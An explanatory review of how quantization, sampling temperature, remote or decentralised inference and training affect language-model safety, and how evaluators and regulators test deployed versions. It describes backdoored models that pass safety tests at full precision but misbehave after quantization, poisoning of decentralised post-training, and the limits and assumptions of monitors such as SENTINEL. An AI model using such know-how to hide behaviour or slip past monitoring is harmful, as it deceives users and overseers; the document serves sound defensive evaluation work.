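Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it can't read the prompt or the activations. Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several machines so that none can read it alone, which works only if the machines don't combine their shares. Cunningham, drawing on earlier work, estimates that homomorphic encryption is 100 to 1,000 times slower than normal computation and multiparty computation 8 to 50 times slower. If a model would normally write a 200-token answer in five seconds, homomorphic encryption would stretch that to between about eight and 83 minutes.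 In principle neither method changes the answers, although practical versions often replace some of the model's operations with approximations.

Protected hardware is much faster. Cunningham estimates that it takes two to three times the normal running time. A special area of the chip decrypts the data and runs the calculations, while the rest of the computer, including its owner's software, can read that data only in encrypted form. The user has to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a way to observe the protected area from outside. Cunningham didn't measure any of these slowdowns or test the methods against an attacker, so the figures are only a rough guide. Protected hardware still looks like the most practical choice for someone who has a very sensitive prompt and no computer that can run the model.

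### Checking other people's work

Even if the prompt is hidden from a remote server, the server can change the activations it passes on or run different weights from the ones its owner agreed to use. The owner might load a more heavily quantized copy to save memory, which could unintentionally weaken refusals. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the server itself makes the change.

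The most direct check is to have a second machine repeat each calculation, but that uses half the available computers for checking. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a cheaper method for training a model across many untrusted machines. Several workers run copies of the same group of layers, called a stage, on different pieces of text. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and keep a running average of what each stage normally produces:

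m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · (average of the workers' latest activations)

With β = 0.9, an old average of 2 and a latest average of 3 give a new value of 2.1, so one strange batch has little influence. The verifier then measures how far each worker's activations are from the running average, using four different measures of distance. It flags a worker whose distance d is unusual compared with recent honest ones:

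|d − median| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

Here q₁ and q₃ are the lower and upper ends of the middle half of recent distances. If q₁ is 0.45, q₃ is 0.55, the median is 0.5 and k is 1.5, a distance of 0.65 or more triggers a flag. SENTINEL adjusts k to keep false alarms rare, and it applies the same check to the gradients that flow back through the stages. It normally bans a worker after five violations, but an extreme violation leads to an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a worker, it alerts the verifiers further along so that they don't flag honest workers for passing on bad data.

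In the main experiment, 128 workers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried 12 ways of corrupting activations. Without checks, these raised the final loss from 3.82 to as much as 11.76. With SENTINEL, the final loss never exceeded 3.84. SENTINEL banned most attackers after six or seven training steps.

SENTINEL was less reliable with corrupted gradients. It caught nobody in four of those 12 tests, and the final loss reached 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that undetected attacks do little damage, but that increase corresponds to about 19% higher perplexity. They also ran tests in which different workers used different attacks:

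| Model | Malicious workers caught | Flagged workers who were malicious | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-0.6B | 92.3% | 83.7% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-4-0.4B | 92.3% | 73.5% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3-1B | 97.2% | 94.6% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama-3-4B | 68.6% | 94.9% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

The loss stayed close to normal in every case, although the system missed nearly a third of the attackers on the largest model. On Llama-4-0.4B, about a quarter of the workers it flagged were honest, which could drive away volunteers.

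Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against an adaptive attacker who knew how it worked and kept the same kind of running average. SENTINEL caught every worker that attacked this way. This is better evidence than most of the privacy defences have, but it covers only one adaptive strategy.

The method also assumes that the verifiers and the first and last stages are honest, that training begins with a period free of attackers, and that honest workers form a majority at every stage. The experiment met the last assumption by placing exactly two malicious workers in each of 16 groups of eight. If those 32 attackers had joined the groups at random, the chance that at least one group lacked an honest majority would have been more than 80%. Larger groups would reduce this risk.

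Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an undetected attacker can move the trained model only a limited distance from a good solution. But the proof concerns the training loss, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests while its loss barely changes. This matters because a single participant can compromise a model's safety during shared post-training, as Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. Federated training is also vulnerable to malicious clients, but its server can at least examine each client's whole update.

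SENTINEL's results don't carry over to inference. In training, a few bad steps out of thousands do little harm, so SENTINEL can wait for several violations before banning a worker. In inference, a single altered answer may harm the user before the worker is banned. Monitors built for shared inference are not yet dependable either. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that they can miss interference or blame the wrong participant.

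## Testing the model that is deployed

A quantized model can look as safe as the original on one test and clearly worse on another. Multiple-choice tests often show little change, while tests of written answers tend to show more. Some of the written answers that appear harmful can be garbled text, however.

### Multiple choice and written answers

*Jagged Robustness* tested Qwen3-4B with both multiple-choice and free-response tests, using 300 items per test. In the multiple-choice tests, the software calculated the model's probability of giving each option and took the most likely one as its answer, without the model writing anything. In the free-response tests, the model wrote its answers and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged them.

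| Test | Type | 16 bits | 4 bits | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct | Multiple choice | 71.6% | 67.3% | −4.4 |
| Science, correct | Multiple choice | 49.7% | 44.7% | −5.0 |
| Social bias, correct | Multiple choice | 42.0% | 39.0% | −3.0 |
| Ethics, correct | Multiple choice | 68.2% | 62.9% | −5.4 |
| Truthfulness, correct | Multiple choice | 51.5% | 51.9% | +0.4 |
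| Explicit instructions followed | Written | 83.3% | 82.3% | −1.0 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | Written | 14.7% | 19.0% | +4.3 |
| Deceptive requests fulfilled | Written | 42.7% | 53.7% | +11.0 |

On the multiple-choice tests, the safety-related scores fell by about as much as the general ones, so those tests alone would show no special loss of safety. In its written answers, however, the 4-bit model complied with many more deceptive requests while still following clear instructions.

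With 300 items, the 11-point rise has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 4.3-point rise could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't repeat the tests with different random seeds or calculate confidence intervals. The result also depends on the format. An AWQ version, which also has 4-bit weights, complied with deceptive requests only 2.7 points more often and with harmful ones 3.7 points less often.

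The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to do much worse. At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of its answers that were incoherent also rose, from 3% to 42%. The researchers called an answer incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats:

R = (total sequences − distinct sequences) / total sequences

These figures limit how much of the increase can be real. The test had 450 requests. At 4 bits, the judge counted 349 answers as harmful compliance and 101 as not, while 189 answers were incoherent. At least 88 incoherent answers must therefore have counted as compliance. That leaves at most 261 coherent harmful answers, compared with at least 241 at 16 bits. Coherent compliance rose by 20 requests at most, not by the 94 that the headline figures suggest. (The check is imperfect, since a repetitive answer can still contain something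 harmful.)

Multiple-choice tests did not reveal this collapse either. The 1.7B model's scores on them changed by at most about 5 points, while the share of programming tasks it solved fell from 41% to 9%.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. If z is the model's raw score for a token, the probability of picking token i at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

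Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request can begin with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to a harmful answer. At a sampling temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. At T = 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at T = 0 the software always picks "I". A test at T = 0 would record a refusal every time, although a user at T = 1 would get a harmful answer one time in five.

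*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 answers. The results are fairly reassuring about quantization. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

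Temperature was a larger risk than quantization. At T = 1, the decisions of vulnerable models became very unstable, with a flip rate of up to 53%, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The two did not generally worsen each other's effects. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

That conclusion seems right for the formats they tested, but they used GPTQ only at 8 bits. In Kadadekar's study, 4-bit GPTQ versions had some of the largest losses, and AWQ also removed many refusals from small Llama models. To apply the rule, a developer would also still have to test whether a model is "strongly aligned".

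The effect of temperature also varies between models. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama-based models always gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no clear difference.

A single run can give a misleading result, even at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that 5% to 12% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others at temperature 0, compared with 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Small differences in how graphics cards add numbers probably cause some of the variation at temperature 0. The judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at that setting.

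Any study that counts changed answers after compression, including those that use Xu and colleagues' flip rate, should first check how many answers change when the uncompressed model is run again. If a compression format flips 3% of refusals, some of those flips might have happened without compression.

### Other languages

Testing a model only in English can miss damage in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found that quantization reduced safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Quantization methods that recalculate their scales while the model runs were more stable than methods that set the scales in advance.

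The same study's results are more mixed than its conclusion that quantization consistently makes models less fair. On one widely used stereotype test, Qwen-2.5-7B's overall score improved under all five quantization methods. Llama-3.1-8B's scores for fairness in detecting toxic comments changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Social bias

Many bias studies use BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. For example, a passage about an old man and a young man in a phone shop might be followed by the question "Which of them struggles with technology?"

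An unchanged average score on such tests can hide many changed answers. If ten answers out of 100 become biased and ten others stop being biased, the score stays the same, although a fifth of the answers have changed. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found this pattern in 50 quantized versions of ten models. On one dataset, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. Answers the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

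Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. But Hua and colleagues found no general tendency towards more or less bias, and only 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found a clear shift toward stereotyped answers at 3 bits. They ran 12,148 BBQ questions five times on each version of three models. Among the questions on which the full-precision model never chose the stereotype, the 3-bit model chose it at least once on 6.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Phi-3.5-mini.

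This way of counting can only reveal new bias, because every question starts at zero, and some would appear by chance alone. But the 8-bit versions showed new bias on less than 1% of the questions, so chance explains little of the result. The overall share of stereotyped answers also rose, from 17.5% to 24.2%, as the models answered "unknown" less often.

Rath and Maliakkal write that standard quality measures don't reveal these changes, which is only partly true. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 2.8% to 10.5%, and 2.2% to 5.6% of the questions showed new bias. At 3 bits, Phi-3.5-mini's perplexity rose by 83%, which is large enough that it should concern anyone who checks it. Mistral-7B supports their claim better, since its perplexity rose by only 10%.

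Models compressed to the same number of bits can also behave differently. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared two 4-bit formats of the same model on 7,867 ambiguous questions. NVFP4 raised the share of stereotyped answers by 2.9 percentage points, while W4A16, which leaves activations at 16 bits, had no measurable effect. Nearly all the increase came from the model answering more often, rather than favouring stereotypes more when it answered. The two formats also used different low-level software, so the rounding may not be the only cause.

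### What refusal tests leave out

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) asked models to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers, and Gemma-4-31B in 63.4%. The paper calls these answers rebuttals.

He also measured how many bits per weight each file used. Two files labelled "3-bit" used 4.01 and 4.31, because the format keeps some tables at higher precision. In versions with at least 4.0 measured bits, the share of rebuttals changed by −1.1 to +4.4 percentage points. All four versions with 2.8 bits or fewer gave many fewer rebuttals. The table shows changes from full precision in percentage points. Bonsai-27B is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that another company retrained for 1-bit weights.

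| Model | Measured bits | Rebuttals, all answers | Rebuttals, excluding repeated openings | Endorsements, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | −27.5 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | −25.0 | +20.4 |

The two Qwen versions often repeated the opening they were given, in 26% and 53% of their answers. Gemma and Bonsai continued the text and endorsed the stereotype more often. The usual short tests barely detected this. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests. Gemma's refusal rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, but it answered every question correctly on a multiple-choice bias test.

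Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge, mislabelled 134 repeated openings as endorsements until Ferrara added a rule to exclude them. A second judge, Google's Gemini, put the rise in Gemma's endorsements at 5.0 points, compared with Claude's 16.9, so only Bonsai's rise is large according to both judges. A human annotator who read 80 answers roughly agreed with Claude about endorsements but found far fewer rebuttals (47% against Claude's 76%). The changes between versions are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute levels.

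Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits per weight. Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit models may fall in that gap. Their weights are quantized in groups of 64, and if each group also stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, the models use 3.5 bits per weight. The two studies may therefore agree more closely than the nominal bit widths suggest, with the damage starting somewhere below 4 measured bits per weight.

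### Models that change when compressed

Researchers including Dong, Li and Guo have built models that pass safety tests at full precision but misbehave after quantization, and others have done the same with pruning.

Someone who downloads full-precision weights from an unknown source and compresses them can't rely on tests of the full-precision version, even if those tests were honest and thorough. The safest course is to start from weights published by the original developer and test the compressed version before using it. A clean result applies only to the format tested, because another format rounds the same weights differently.

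### Testing against an attacker who adapts

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers, recommends designing an adaptive attack after the defence is final and restricting it only by the limits that the defence's developers set on the attacker.

Those limits need to be explicit because attackers have different levels of access. Some can only send prompts, while others can also choose the temperature, read the activations or retrain the weights. A defence that works well against an attacker who can only send prompts may be useless against one who can retrain the weights.

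The tester then has to adapt the attack to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. They conclude that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report that none of 12 defences for language models withstood strong adaptive attacks.

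A tester who tries several attacks should count a request as broken if any of them works. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the requests and another succeeds on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every request.

Tests should also give the attacker enough steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) repeats earlier advice to plot success against the number of attack steps and check that doubling the steps doesn't raise it. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. When a proper adaptive test isn't possible, evaluators should say so, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does for the one defence its researchers couldn't test adaptively within their budget.

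Deployed models often combine several changes, such as a quantized model with an adapter and a compressed cache. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since four weight formats, three cache settings, five adapters and two temperatures make 120. Operators can instead test the exact combination users will get, and test again when any part changes. Prasad and Pal found that the effects of quantization and temperature don't compound, which is encouraging, but the finding covers only that pair. Le treats fine-tuning a quantized model, another combination, as a separate safety problem.

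A test should also limit how much ability the attacked model may lose, as TamperBench does.

### Samples and judges

Small tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model refuses all n requests in a test, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A service that receives 100,000 similar requests could therefore fulfil about 1,000 of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't. Testing more requests of the same kinds, for example, wouldn't show how the model handles a kind that the test left out.

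More tries raise the attack success rate, so a report should give the average rate, the share of requests that succeeded at least once, and the number of tries.

Agreement between judges also needs some context. If two judges each label 90% of answers as refusals at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

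In that example, 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Kadadekar reports a kappa of 0.873 alongside the 89.9% agreement between his two judges, so chance explains little of their agreement.

### Naming the version tested

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara proposes that evaluators state the precision and configuration of every model they test, and that they test compressed versions again on open-ended writing in more than one language.

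Someone would need more than a label such as "4-bit" to reproduce a quantized model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the original weights, the quantization method and group size, the calibration data, the precision of weights and activations, any layers left out, the software and its version, and the hardware. It also recommends comparing the compressed model with its exact baseline, item by item and task by task, instead of publishing one average.

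*HindsightBench* (2026) shows how much numerical precision can affect a test result. The benchmark tests whether models use knowledge of later events when asked to make decisions as of an earlier date. One measured effect in Qwen3.6-27B was 19.3 points with an 8-bit floating-point format, but only 5.6 points in a repeat at another precision, with a margin of error that included zero. If precision is not reported, two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

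Ferrara's proposal would take little effort and is worth adopting. It would at least let downloaders see when a published score came from a different version, but someone still has to test the version they use.

### What the rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring developers to test the model that is deployed. Its safety chapter is voluntary and applies to developers of the most capable models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Developers that sign it agree to describe the versions they release, including differences in risk, and to explain how test scores compare across versions and settings. If they deliberately change a model in a way that seriously undermines the case that it is safe, they must reassess the risks and update their report before releasing the changed model. They must also make their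 safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they distribute the model.

A developer's own 4-bit release would plausibly count as a version under these terms. Most people who compress or adapt someone else's model have no comparable duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model takes on a model provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean fine-tuning it on roughly 5 trillion more, and calibrating a quantized model takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

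Anyone who crossed the threshold would normally have to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines behind these answers aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few current modifications are expected to meet the threshold. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small developers paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of safety risk, since even fine-tuning that uses very little of it can remove refusals.

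Voluntary disclosure is not enough. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that developers of open-weight models were testing comprehensively for the risks that remain after someone removes the safeguards. A library like Ollama's could run a standard safety test once on each file it hosts, which would benefit everyone who downloads the file. Users who then add an adapter, compress the cache or raise the temperature would still need to test the result themselves.
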